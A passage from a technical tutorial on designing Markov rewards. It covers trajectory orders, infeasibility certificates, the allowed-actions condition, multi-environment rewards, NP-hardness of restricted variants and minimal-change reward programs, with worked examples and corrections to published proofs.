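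Alice's third option is to rank trajectories, the actual sequences of states and actions, instead of policies. All the trajectories in an order have the same length N and begin in s0. The return of a trajectory is

```
G = R(s_0, a_0) + γ R(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^(N−1) R(s_(N−1), a_(N−1))
```

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. This is again a dot product of the reward with a list of known numbers, which are now the discounted visits along that one trajectory. The program is the same as for policy orders with these lists in place of the occupancy measures. It is simpler to set up, because the calculation involves no expectation. Once Alice has written down the trajectories, she doesn't need the transition probabilities.

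The published constraint for trajectories has a sign error. It requires the return of trajectory i minus the return of trajectory j to be at most ε, while the program maximizes ε. A larger ε only loosens that constraint, so the program is unbounded for every order, even if we limit the entries of the reward. If trajectory i is the worse of the two, the difference has to be at most −ε.

Alice can express distinctions with trajectories that she can't express with deterministic policies. In Example A with N = 3, the agent visits s0, s1 and s0 again. Suppose Alice prefers the actions a1, a1, a2 to the actions a2, a1, a1. No deterministic policy produces either sequence, because the agent acts differently on its two visits to s0. The first sequence's return exceeds the second's by (1 − 0.81) g0 = 0.19 g0, so any reward with g0 > 0 realizes her preference. Abel and colleagues also mention tasks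 with deadlines, such as safely reaching the goal in fewer than thirty steps or else a subgoal in fewer than twenty. But Alice may have to list a great many trajectories.

### Several environments or starting states

All three programs can be extended to find one reward that works in several environments with the same states and actions. Abel and colleagues do this by putting the constraints from all the environments into a single program. For acceptable sets, the fringe is the same in each environment because it depends only on which actions the policies take, but the occupancy measures differ, so Alice has to compute them separately. If all the inequalities share one ε, its optimal value is the smallest margin by which the reward separates the policies in any environment. If that value is positive, the same reward realizes the task in every environment.

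A random starting state requires even less change. Abel and colleagues suggest adding a new start state from which every action leads to the desired distribution over the old states. Taken literally, this creates several copies of each policy that differ only in their irrelevant first action, and unless Alice accepts every copy of a good policy, none of them can be separated from the rest. It is easier to give the new state a single action, or to compute the occupancy measures directly from the starting distribution. The fringe argument still holds, because an improving change doesn't lower any state's value and so can't lower the average.

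## Impossibility proofs: when no Markov reward exists

If the program from the previous section finds a reward, Alice can check it by computing the policies' values. If it reports that no reward exists, she has no reward to test, and the report could be the result of a numerical error. She can instead check a list of weights, obtained from linear programming duality, that proves her requirements contradict one another.

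### Certificates of infeasibility

When Alice requires a good policy g to beat a bad policy b, the reward R must satisfy R · (ρ_g − ρ_b) > 0. Each entry of the difference vector ρ_g − ρ_b is how many more discounted visits g makes to a state-action pair than b does. If a weighted sum of her difference vectors is zero in every entry, with weights that are non-negative and not all zero, then no reward meets her requirements. The dot product of any reward with this sum is 0, but if the reward met her requirements, the dot product would also be a weighted sum of positive numbers and therefore positive.

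The converse is Gordan's theorem: if no reward meets the requirements, such weights exist. They come from the dual of the margin program. For difference vectors d_1, …, d_K and reward entries between −1 and 1,

```
largest ε = smallest possible value of
            sum over (s, a) of |y_1 d_1(s, a) + … + y_K d_K(s, a)|

where y_1, …, y_K ≥ 0 and y_1 + … + y_K = 1
```

If the largest ε is 0, the optimal weights make every entry of the sum zero, so they are the certificate. If it is positive, the same formula can be used to check the margin. For the set {11, 12, 21} in Example A under range realization, the smallest sum is 9.47, with all the weight on the comparison of 21 with 22, which matches the margin found earlier.

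The standard impossible case is the set {12, 21} in Example A, which requires the agent to take each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues compare it to XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two of the required comparisons are enough for a contradiction:

```
12 beats 11:    −4.737 g1 > 0
21 beats 22:     4.737 g1 > 0
```

As before, g1 is the reward for a1 minus the reward for a2 in s1. With a weight of 1 on each comparison, the difference vectors sum to ρ_12 + ρ_21 − ρ_11 − ρ_22, which is zero by the previous section's identity, V_11 + V_22 = V_12 + V_21. Equal and range realization both require these two comparisons, so no Markov reward realizes the set in either sense.

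Equal realization also requires ties. The difference vector of a tie has a dot product of 0 with the reward, so its weight may be negative, as long as some strict comparison has a positive weight. For example, the previous section's certificate for {11, 12, 21} has a weight of 1 on the comparison of 11 with 22 and −1 on each of the two ties.

The same identity rules out some preferences between trajectories. Abel and colleagues suppose that, over two steps in the XOR environment, Alice prefers the action sequences a1, a2 and a2, a1 to a1, a1 and a2, a2. The two preferred trajectories together contain each of the four state-action pairs once, and so do the other two. Both sets therefore have the same total return, so no Markov reward can express Alice's preference.

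Requiring two policies to tie can force two others to tie. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot earns a separate reward for each room it cleans. Suppose the designer doesn't care whether it cleans the attic, so long as it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. The attic must then be worth 0, so cleaning only the attic is worth the same as cleaning nothing.

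### Unreachable states and "always the same direction"

When two policies differ only in states they never reach, like "stay, stay" and "stay, move" in Example B, their difference vector is zero, so a single weight of 1 is a certificate of impossibility. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* overlooks this case when it concludes that the reward of 0 and −1 from the earlier sections always makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one. This is guaranteed only if the policy visits every state. Alice can usually avoid the problem by accepting both policies.

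Abel and colleagues also give the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable set consists of always left, always right, always up and always down. Any two of these policies differ in every cell, so Alice can't change one into another a cell at a time without leaving the set. By the connectivity test in the previous section, no reward realizes the set under either standard. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain the failure differently, by showing that a policy that combines the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal.

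The impossibility argument assumes that both policies are optimal in every cell. If moves are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same cell, an agent that always goes right never leaves its row, so what the policy would do in other rows has no effect on its value. Suppose Alice accepts every policy that keeps to one direction in the cells it visits. A suitable reward then gives 0 for every action in the start cell, 0 for continuing outward along the four straight lines from that cell, and −1 for everything else. The four lines share only the start cell, so their requirements don't conflict. If the start cell is random and could be any cell, every policy can visit every cell, and the task is impossible again.

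Every finite environment in which at least two states offer a choice of actions has an impossible set, because two policies that differ in exactly two states form a disconnected set. The 2021 theorem shows only that some environment has an impossible set, though Abel and colleagues suspected the more general result. Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as a claim about every finite environment, which is slightly too strong. In an environment with a single state, Alice can realize any set by giving 0 for the acceptable actions and −1 for the others. Abel and colleagues also prove that the XOR set remains impossible if Alice may choose the transition probabilities or the discount factor along with the reward. This is because the connectivity test depends only on which actions the policies take.

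The identity behind the certificate does change with the environment. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines two states, 0 and 1, in which the action chosen is the next state. The start state is random, with equal probabilities, and γ is 0.5. Policy 01 takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and so on. Counting visits gives

```
2 V_00 + 2 V_11 = 3 V_01 + V_10
```

This again rules out the XOR set. It also explains the paper's computational result that setting three of the four values equal forces the fourth to equal them. Of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, 12 are possible in this environment. In Example A only 8 are possible, because the best and worst policies must be opposite corners of the rectangle.

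### The convex-hull condition

If we divide the weights in a certificate for range realization by their total and move the bad policies to the other side of the equation, a weighted average of good occupancy measures equals a weighted average of bad ones. The convex hulls of the two groups therefore share a point. Conversely, any shared point gives Alice a certificate. This is why Miura's separation test from the previous section requires the hulls to be disjoint.

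In Example A, {12, 21} and {11, 22} are the two diagonals of the occupancy rectangle, which cross at its centre. Suppose one agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows 12 or 21 forever, while another tosses a coin and follows 11 or 22. Both expect 2.632 visits to each state-action pair in s0 and 2.368 to each in s1. The agents differ in whether their choices in s0 and s1 match, which is what Alice cares about. A Markov reward is assigned to each state-action pair separately, so it can't depend on whether the two choices match.

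Miura connects such sets to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires a preference between two options to hold when both are mixed with the same third option. If Alice prefers 12 to 11 and 21 to 22, the axiom requires her to prefer the first agent's coin toss to the second's. But the two tosses lead to the same expected visits, so every Markov reward gives them the same value.

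A reward with memory can achieve equal realization of policies 12 and 21. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever its action in s1 differs from the action it just took in s0. Policies 12 and 21 are then worth 4.74 each, and the other two are worth 0. Alice can make this reward Markov by including the previous action in the state, but that changes the environment and adds new policies, which she also has to classify.

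Equal realization requires a stricter condition. The smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat containing the good policies, not just their convex hull, must not meet the convex hull of the bad policies. The set {11, 12, 21} fails this condition because three corners of the rectangle determine a plane that also contains the fourth.

### Several rewards with thresholds

Miura also considers giving the agent several rewards, each with its own threshold. A policy is feasible if its start-state value under every reward meets that reward's threshold. Each reward and threshold cuts off part of the occupancy polytope, so several together can isolate a diagonal that one alone cannot.

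For the XOR set, Miura uses two rewards. The first is 1 for a2 and 0 for a1, with a threshold of 2. The second is −1 for a2 and 0 for a1, with a threshold of −8. The discounted number of times the agent takes a2 must therefore be between 2 and 8:

| Policy | First value (at least 2) | Second value (at least −8) | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 12 | 4.74 | −4.74 | yes |
| 21 | 5.26 | −5.26 | yes |
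| 22 | 10 | −10 | no |

Suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the good policies' occupancy measures. This condition nearly always holds for deterministic policies. Miura calls a task consistent if no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one, and proves that such rewards and thresholds exist for every consistent task with deterministic policies. This is because a deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures, so it can't be an average of other points.

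We can write the rewards down without a linear program. For each bad policy b, we define a reward that is 0 for the actions b takes and 1 for all other actions. Under this reward, b earns 0, and every good policy earns more than 0 because it acts differently from b in some state it visits. Any threshold above 0 and no higher than the lowest value among the good policies then excludes b. This uses one reward for each bad policy, though Miura notes that fewer may be enough.

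An agent that maximizes a single reward can't use this kind of specification directly, so Alice needs an agent that can handle constraints. If that agent may randomize, it can also meet the thresholds in ways she didn't intend. In the XOR example, an agent that flips a coin in both states takes a2 for a discounted total of 5 visits. It satisfies both thresholds, but its choices match half the time. If Alice classifies that policy as bad, no number of rewards and thresholds can exclude it, because it lies midway between 12 and 21.

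Skalse and Abate study rules that use several rewards to rank all policies, including randomized ones. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes ranking policies by their worst reward, by the first reward with later ones as tie-breakers, or by the number of thresholds they meet.

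The last of these results applies to rankings of all randomized policies, so it doesn't rule out a reward for Alice, who ranks only the finitely many deterministic ones. As a policy changes gradually, its start-state value also changes gradually, but the number of thresholds it meets jumps, so the two can't rank all randomized policies the same way. A single reward can sometimes reproduce a threshold rule for deterministic policies, as it does for {11, 12, 21}.

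Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy rankings each can express. One of them is the reward machine, which tracks past events in a finite memory and could express the matching rule above. But temporal logic and long-run average reward, among others, can express rankings that reward machines can't. They argue that no formalism can express everything the others can and also be easy to optimize with current techniques.

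### The allowed-actions condition

Skalse and Abate prove a simpler criterion for equal realization when rewards depend on state and action. A set of policies contains exactly the optimal policies for some such reward if and only if we can give each state a non-empty list of allowed actions so that the set consists of all policies that use only allowed actions.

A Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal if and only if, for some choice of allowed actions in each state, the set consists of all policies that take only allowed actions. If the set has this form, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward share the same action values, so the allowed actions in each state are those with the highest value. A policy may also randomize among allowed actions.

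The proof needs a correction for start-state values, because a policy's actions in states it never reaches don't affect its value from the start state. In Example B, let the reward be −1 for moving from s1 and 0 for everything else. "Move, move" is worth −4.74 and the other three policies are worth 0, so those three are optimal from s0. Lists of allowed actions that permit all three must include both actions in both states, so they also permit "move, move". With the correction, the acceptable set must contain exactly the deterministic policies that use only allowed actions in the states they reach from s0. This follows from the gap formula in the first section, since a policy achieves the optimal start-state value exactly when every state-action pair it visits has zero slack at the optimal state values.

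When the reward can be any function of state and action, Alice can decide equal realization without a linear program. This follows from combining the results of Skalse and Abate with those of Abel and colleagues, though neither group states it. For each state, Alice lists the actions that acceptable policies take there, counting only policies that reach the state. She then checks whether every fringe policy takes an unlisted action in some state it reaches. If so, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others realizes the set. If not, no reward does.

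The positive answer is correct because every acceptable policy earns 0 and every fringe policy earns less than 0, so all other bad policies also earn less than 0 by the fringe argument in the previous section. For the negative answer, if a reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal, then each listed action has zero slack, because some acceptable policy takes that action in a state the policy reaches. A fringe policy that uses only listed actions in the states it reaches is therefore also optimal.

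In Example A, the policies 12 and 21 put both actions on both lists. The fringe policies 11 and 22 use only listed actions, so {12, 21} fails. For {11, 12}, the list for s0 contains only a1, and both fringe policies take a2 in s0, so the set passes. Each state has three possible non-empty lists, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 sets are realizable, matching the table in the previous section. The proportion falls quickly in larger environments. With four states and three actions, if every policy reaches every state, 7⁴ = 2,401 sets pass out of about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

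To run the test, Alice must know which transitions are possible, but she does not need to know their probabilities or the discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result. Given a reward's optimal policies at one discount factor, one can construct another reward that has the same optimal policies at a different discount factor, though the ranking of the other policies may change.

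Alice still needs the linear program for range realization, because {11, 12, 21} fails the test but is range-realizable. She also needs it when rewards are restricted. For example, "move, move" in Example B passes the test, but a state-only reward makes it optimal only when x = y, and then all policies tie.

### One reward for several environments

To find one reward for several environments, Alice puts the constraints from all of them into one program. The difference vectors in a certificate can then come from different environments, so a task may have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

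Abel and colleagues prove that a single state-only reward cannot always make the chosen policies optimal in two environments. Their example uses two environments with the same three states and two actions. From s0, the agent goes to s1 or s2 with equal probability, whichever action it takes. In the first environment, a1 then keeps the agent where it is, and a2 moves it between s1 and s2. In the second, these effects are swapped. Alice wants a1 in s1 and a2 in s2, and accepts either action in s0. Her policies lead to s1 and stay there in the first environment, so a state-only reward must be higher in s1 than in s2. In the second, they lead to s2 and stay there, so the reward must be higher in s2. A state-only reward can easily meet either requirement, but not both.

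They suspected that similar examples exist for rewards that also depend on the action. A reward of −1 for a2 in s1 and for a1 in s2, and 0 otherwise, works in both of their environments, so their own example isn't one. For equal realization, no such example exists when every policy reaches every state in every environment. The lists of allowed actions are then the same in every environment, so if the set is realizable in one, the same reward of 0 and −1 realizes it in all.

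For range realization, though, their suspicion is correct. Suppose there are three states and two actions, the actions don't affect where the agent goes, and Alice accepts policies that take a1 in at least two states. In three environments, let the expected visits to s0, s1 and s2 be in the ratios 1:1:1, 3:1:1 and 1:3:1. In each environment by itself, she can make a1 worth more in states with fewer visits, so that each state contributes equally. Now let h0, h1 and h2 be the amounts by which the reward for a1 exceeds the reward for a2 in the three states. A single reward R(s, a) would have to satisfy

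```
first environment:     h0 + h1 > h2      (a1 in s0 and s1 beats a1 in s2 only)
second environment:    h1 + h2 > 3 h0    (a1 in s1 and s2 beats a1 in s0 only)
third environment:     h0 + h2 > 3 h1    (a1 in s0 and s2 beats a1 in s1 only)
```

Adding the last two inequalities gives h2 > h0 + h1, which contradicts the first. After we divide each comparison by the number of visits to the least-visited state, the weights in the certificate are therefore 2, 1 and 1.

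Letting the reward also depend on the next state can give Alice more freedom when she needs one reward for all environments, because the reward's average over next states can differ between them.

Some tasks have a reward that works in many environments, so Abel and colleagues go too far when they take their theorem to mean that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will be in. Their claim is closer to the truth for tasks that refer to what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks. In any one environment, the designer can work out which states allow a return and penalize entering the others. In another environment, different states may allow a return, and the same rewards would penalize the wrong ones. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward gives the intended ranking of policies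 in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on the transition probabilities.

Engineers who tune rewards by hand encounter the same kind of conflict. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes how changing a reward to correct a robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. When designers instead wrote a separate reward for each environment, they needed 51.4% less time on average. Such conflicts don't prove that a common reward is impossible, because the designer may not have found it. For a small environment with known transitions, the pooled program can determine whether one exists.

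## Complexity results: what the programs cost and which variants are hard

Alice can use these programs only if they are small enough to write down and solve. Abel and colleagues prove that reward design for acceptable sets, policy orders and trajectory orders takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This can still be a large number of steps when the input is enormous.

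### What the running time is measured against

The input consists of an environment and a task. The environment is a table of |S| × |A| × |S| transition probabilities for |S| states and |A| actions, and the task is a list of policies, trajectories or comparisons. The input's length also depends on how many digits its numbers have, because standard polynomial-time methods for linear programming, such as Karmarkar's from 1984, take longer when the coefficients have more digits.

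For policy orders, Abel and colleagues let N be the largest of |S|, |A| and the number of comparisons. They estimate about N steps to compute the occupancy measures and N³ to solve the program. The first estimate leaves out the work for each policy. Computing one occupancy measure requires solving |S| linear equations, which takes about |S|³ steps by Gaussian elimination. Since |S| ≤ N, the total is still polynomial in N.

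The programs from the earlier sections have these sizes, not counting the normalization or a margin variable:

```
One policy, state-only reward (Ng and Russell)
    unknowns:     |S|
    constraints:  |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities

One policy, duality form
    unknowns:     |S||A| + |S|
    constraints:  |S||A| inequalities and 1 equality

k acceptable policies, equal realization
    unknowns:     |S||A|
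    constraints:  at most k|S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, and k − 1 equalities
```

The duality form has one unknown for each reward entry and one for each state value. The normalization in Kim and colleagues' 2026 paper adds another equality and requires each reward entry to be non-negative. With 20 states and 3 actions, Ng and Russell's program has 20 unknowns and 40 inequalities, while the duality form has 80 unknowns and 61 constraints, and both are small problems for an ordinary computer.

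The larger program isn't necessarily slower to solve. Each Bellman inequality contains one reward entry, the value of one state and the values of the states that can come next. If only a few states can come next, most coefficients are zero, which solvers can exploit. Ng and Russell's form has fewer unknowns, but its matrix inverse usually puts most of those unknowns into every inequality.

### Long lists and short descriptions

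Suppose there are 20 states and 3 actions, every policy visits every state, and Alice allows two actions in each state. She can describe this task with a list of 40 state-action pairs, but Algorithm 1 takes as input every acceptable policy, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. A fringe policy takes the forbidden action in one state and allowed actions in the other 19, so there are 20 × 2¹⁹ = 10,485,760 fringe policies. The program therefore solves for 60 reward entries under more than 11 million constraints.

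The algorithm is still polynomial in the length of its input, because the list of policies is so long. With the short description, Alice doesn't need the list. By the allowed-actions condition in the previous section, a reward of 0 for the 40 allowed pairs and −1 for the other 20 realizes the set. If the reward must take a restricted form, such as depending only on the state, she can use the Bellman slack from the first section:

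```
find        R and v
subject to  slack(s, a) = 0    for every allowed pair
            slack(s, a) ≥ δ    for every forbidden pair
```

Here δ is any positive number. The program has 40 equalities and 20 inequalities, and its solutions make exactly the acceptable policies optimal.

Alice can include as many policies in an order as she likes, up to all |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues give the same number as a bound on the comparisons. That bound is enough if she ranks the policies in a single chain, but it is too low for some partial orders. For example, if she ranks each of four policies above each of four others, she makes 16 comparisons among 8 policies.

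Trajectory orders have the same problem. Abel and colleagues' example, reaching a goal in fewer than thirty steps, can be stated in one short sentence, but with four actions there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ action sequences of length 30.

### Rewards with only two values

The linear programs can set each reward to any real number. Sometimes rewards may need to be 0 or 1, for example because a sensor detects only success or failure. Abel and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, it is NP-hard to decide whether a reward on next states can realize a given policy order, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their proof includes the restriction, but their formal definition of the problem omits it. Without it, the problem is an ordinary linear program.

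The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, monotone 3-SAT, into a policy order. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. "Monotone" means that no clause mixes negated and unnegated variables. With one correction in the last step, the translation goes as follows:

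1. The agent makes a single choice, in the start state. Each action leads at random to one of several terminal states, which carry the rewards. A policy is therefore just an action, and its value is the average reward of the terminal states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The action "zero" always leads to one terminal state, and the action "one" always leads to another. Alice ranks "one" above "zero", so these two states must have rewards of 1 and 0.
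3. Each variable p gets two terminal states, p and not-p, and an action that leads to each with probability 1/2. Alice ranks this action above "zero" and below "one". The average of the two rewards must then lie strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of them is 1. If it is the reward of state p, the variable is true.
4. For the clause "p or q or r", an action leads to the states p, q and r with equal probability. Alice ranks it above "zero", so at least one of the three rewards must be 1.
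5. For the clause "not p or not q or not r", an action leads to the three negated states with equal probability. Alice ranks this action above "zero" too.

A reward that realizes the order exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The translation is short, with 2n + 2 terminal states, n + m + 2 actions and 2n + m + 1 comparisons for a formula with n variables and m clauses.

The published proof ranks the action in step 5 below "one", but it should rank it above "zero". The published ranking requires only that one of the negated states have reward 0, which makes p, q or r true, but the clause is satisfied only if one of these variables is false. With the published ranking, setting every variable to true satisfies all the comparisons, whatever the formula. Ranking the action above "zero" repairs the proof and also works for clauses that mix negated and unnegated variables.

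The problem is hard because rewards are restricted to two values. If Alice can use any real number, she can give "zero" a reward of 0, "one" a reward of 1, and every other terminal state a reward of 0.5. This satisfies every comparison for every formula, so the linear program always finds a reward and gives no information about the formula. The same reward works if the permitted values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a hardness proof for those three values would need a different construction.

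Alice can solve equal realization with rewards on state-action pairs in polynomial time using only two reward values. The previous section showed that if any reward realizes an acceptable set, one that uses only 0 and −1 does too. Adding 1 to every entry changes these values to 1 and 0 without changing the ranking. Abel and colleagues' conclusion that efficient reward design needs infinitely many reward values is therefore too general.

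### Changing an existing reward as little as possible

Bob may already have a reward, and Alice may want to change it as little as possible while making her target policy win by a margin. In optimization this is called an inverse problem: one is given a solution and looks for the smallest change to the objective that makes it optimal. If R₀ is the existing reward, the problem is

```
minimize    size of (R − R₀)
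subject to  the target policy beats its alternatives by the required margin
```

The constraints are the same linear inequalities as before. Minimizing the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change again gives a linear program. Minimizing the Euclidean distance gives a quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

When Alice designed a reward from scratch, she could multiply it by any positive number, but here the existing reward fixes the scale. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the example of a five-dollar discount, which is too small to influence someone buying a car.

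In Example B, suppose the existing reward is x = 1 in s0 and y = 0 in s1. The target policy, which moves to s1 and stays there, is worth 1, while staying in s0 is worth 10. Alice requires a gap of y − x ≥ 0.2. The gap is now −1, so she has to raise it by 1.2, either by lowering x or by raising y:

| What Alice minimizes | New x | New y | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.849 |
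| Largest change | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 − t | 1.2 − t | 1.2 |
| Expected payments to Bob, none negative | 1 | 1.2 | 10.8 |

The third row has a solution for every t from 0 to 1.2, because lowering x adds as much to the objective as raising y by the same amount. A solver might return (1, 1.2), (−0.2, 0) or any point between them. Under the Euclidean solution, the target has value 5.8, "move, move" has 4.95 and staying in s0 has 4.

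The last row uses Zhang and Parkes's linear program for what they call policy teaching. Alice makes nonnegative payments to Bob for visiting certain states, and she minimizes the total discounted payments he collects under the target policy. In Example B, Bob visits s0 once and s1 nine times, so payments d0 and d1 cost her d0 + 9 d1. The cheapest option is to pay 1.2 for each visit to s1. The program can also include a spending limit, but then it may have no solution. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) also gives a linear program for a target policy fixed in advance.

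Alice can save more if the new reward may depend on the action. A gap of 0.2 in y − x is a gap of 0.18 in action value. The smallest Euclidean change that gives both states this gap is:

| State and action | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0, stay | 1 | 0.43 |
| s0, move | 1 | 1.03 |
| s1, stay | 0 | 0.57 |
| s1, move | 0 | −0.03 |

The Euclidean size of this change is 0.80. Measured over the same four entries, the state-only solution (0.4, 0.6) has size 1.2.

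*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for agents that maximize their undiscounted average reward per step, assuming that every policy keeps visiting every state. Comparing the target only with its one-state neighbours, as in the fringe argument, reduces the number of inequalities from |A|^|S| − 1 to |S||A| − |S|. For 20 states and 3 actions, the number falls from about 3.5 billion to 40.

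Their problem always has a solution, because Alice can keep the rewards for the target's actions unchanged and lower the others until every policy that differs from the target in one state is worse than the target by the margin. The required reductions give an upper bound on the cost. In Example B, which is discounted, this method lowers the rewards for staying in s0 and moving from s1 by 1.08 each, a change of Euclidean size 1.53, almost twice the minimum.

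If Alice doesn't know Bob's existing reward, she can use Zhang and Parkes's method of repeated guessing. She picks a reward that explains his current policy, offers payments that would induce the target policy if the guess were right, and observes what he does. If he doesn't adopt the target policy, she uses his new policy to add linear constraints on his reward. They prove that the method takes at most as many rounds as the number of cubes with side ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) needed to cover the possible rewards, where ε is the required gap.

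With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and rewards between −1 and 1, there are 180 cubes along each dimension and up to 180²⁰ in total for 20 states. Better ways of choosing the guess reduce the number of rounds, with high probability, to the order of the logarithm of the size of the search space. The natural logarithm of 180²⁰ is about 104.

### When any acceptable policy will do

These programs are easy to solve because Alice names the target policy in advance. She might instead have her own reward for what Bob does and want the best policy she can get him to follow with a limited budget for payments. Zhang and Parkes (2008) prove that this problem is NP-hard in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*.

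Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable collection of items whose total weight doesn't exceed a limit. Bob decides on one item after another, and taking an item lowers his reward by its weight and gives Alice its value. Alice must pay him that weight to make him willing to take the item, so her budget is set to the weight limit. The proof scales up the rewards and payments to cancel the discounting. The problem is hard because Alice has to choose which items she wants Bob to take; working out the payments for a given list is simple.

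Zhang and Parkes formulate the problem as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each state-action pair, a 0-or-1 unknown records whether Bob takes that action in that state. They report solving cases with 20 states and 5 actions. Such programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but the hardness proof doesn't rule out fast solutions for particular environments.

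Banihashem and colleagues remove Alice's budget and have her minimize the Euclidean change to an existing reward, under the requirement described earlier that near-optimal deterministic policies take only allowed actions in the states they visit. They prove that finding the smallest such change is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a change within a factor of √((|S||A|)^(1−p)) of the minimum, for any fixed p between 0 and 1. These results hold for any fixed positive margin and discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

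A single state with three actions is enough to show how this requirement differs from the earlier ones. Suppose the existing rewards are 5 for a forbidden action F and 4 and 1 for two allowed actions, A and B, and that the actions don't affect where the agent goes next. The required margin is 1, measured in reward:

| Requirement | New rewards for F, A, B | Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both others | 4, 5, 1 | 1.41 |
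| B beats both others | 3, 3, 4 | 3.74 |
| A and B tie, and both beat F | 2.67, 3.67, 3.67 | 3.56 |
| A and B both beat F | 2.5, 4, 3.5 | 3.54 |
| At least one of A and B beats F | 4, 5, 1 | 1.41 |

In the first four rows, every inequality must hold, so the permitted rewards form a convex set. The last row is Banihashem and colleagues' requirement, which permits rewards where A or B beats F by at least 1. This set isn't convex. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 are both permitted, but their average, 0, 0.5, 0.5, isn't, because A and B each beat F by only 0.5.

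In a larger environment, a reward is permitted if some admissible policy beats every inadmissible policy by the margin. These conditions are linear once that admissible policy is fixed. But Alice can choose any admissible policy, so the permitted rewards form a union of convex sets, one for each admissible policy. A linear or quadratic program can search one of these sets but not the whole union.

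The number of policies in the admissible set does not by itself explain the difficulty, although Banihashem and colleagues attribute it to that number, which can be exponential. In the earlier example with 20 states, the acceptable set had over a million policies, but requiring all of them to be optimal took only 60 constraints. Minimizing the Euclidean change in the reward under those constraints would be a quadratic program, which is still easy to solve.

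Banihashem and colleagues show that even the "some admissible policy" version of the problem is easy when actions don't affect where the agent goes next. Alice can then treat each state separately and make the allowed action with the highest existing reward the best one, as with A in the table.

The hardness comes from combining this freedom with actions that affect future states, so Alice can't choose separately in each state. The proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given list of three-element sets can cover all 3k elements. In the corresponding environment, the first step takes the agent at random to a state for one of the elements or to a special state.

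Each element's state has one forbidden action, plus one allowed action for each set that contains the element. Each allowed action leads to its set's state. With the existing rewards, the allowed actions don't beat the forbidden one by enough. Raising the reward in a set's state by 1 fixes this for all three of the set's elements.

The special state limits how often Alice can do this. Its forbidden action leads to a random set's state, so raising the set states' rewards by much more than k in total makes that action too valuable. If k sets cover all the elements, she can raise only those k rewards by 1 each, for a Euclidean change of √k. If not, she has to change rewards elsewhere. The proof includes many copies of the element states and the special state to make the total change large in that case, so even an approximate solution is hard to find.

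Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the problem is simplified to making a single admissible policy beat all others, choosing the best policy for this purpose is also NP-hard. Their practical method is a local search that starts from one admissible policy and repeatedly tries others, solving a convex problem to find a reward for each candidate.

When the target policy doesn't visit every state, that convex problem only approximates the smallest change. The fringe argument from an earlier section gives an exact version of polynomial size. For each state the target visits and each alternative action there, we add a separate list of state values. These values must satisfy the Bellman inequalities for the alternative action, the target's actions in the other states it visits, and every action in the states it doesn't visit. In each list, the start-state value must be lower than the target's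 by at least the margin. The lists add at most |S|²(|A| − 1) unknowns.

### Continuous states and actions

If the state is the position of a robot arm, there are infinitely many states. R and v are then functions instead of finite lists, and each of the infinitely many state-action pairs has a Bellman inequality. Kamoutsi and colleagues reduce this to a finite program in two steps.

The first step is to write both functions as weighted sums of chosen basis functions, such as polynomials:

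```
R(s, a) = w_1 f_1(s, a) + … + w_p f_p(s, a)
v(s)    = z_1 h_1(s) + … + z_q h_q(s)
```

The unknowns are now the p + q weights, and the constraints are still linear in them. Kamoutsi and colleagues call this step a tightening, because it leaves fewer functions to choose from. The remaining functions may not include one that satisfies every constraint exactly, so the program has to allow small violations. Better basis functions can reduce these violations, but more computing time can't.

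The second step draws state-action pairs at random and keeps only their Bellman inequalities. This relaxes the linear program, because a solution may violate inequalities that weren't drawn. Kamoutsi and colleagues use the scenario approach to limit this risk, and derive approximate solutions with explicit sample sizes.

A standard result of the scenario approach applies to convex programs with d unknowns that have a solution for every sample. With probability at least 1 − β, the solution violates at most a fraction η of all the constraints if the number of sampled constraints is at least

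```
N = (2/η) × [d + ln(1/β)]
```

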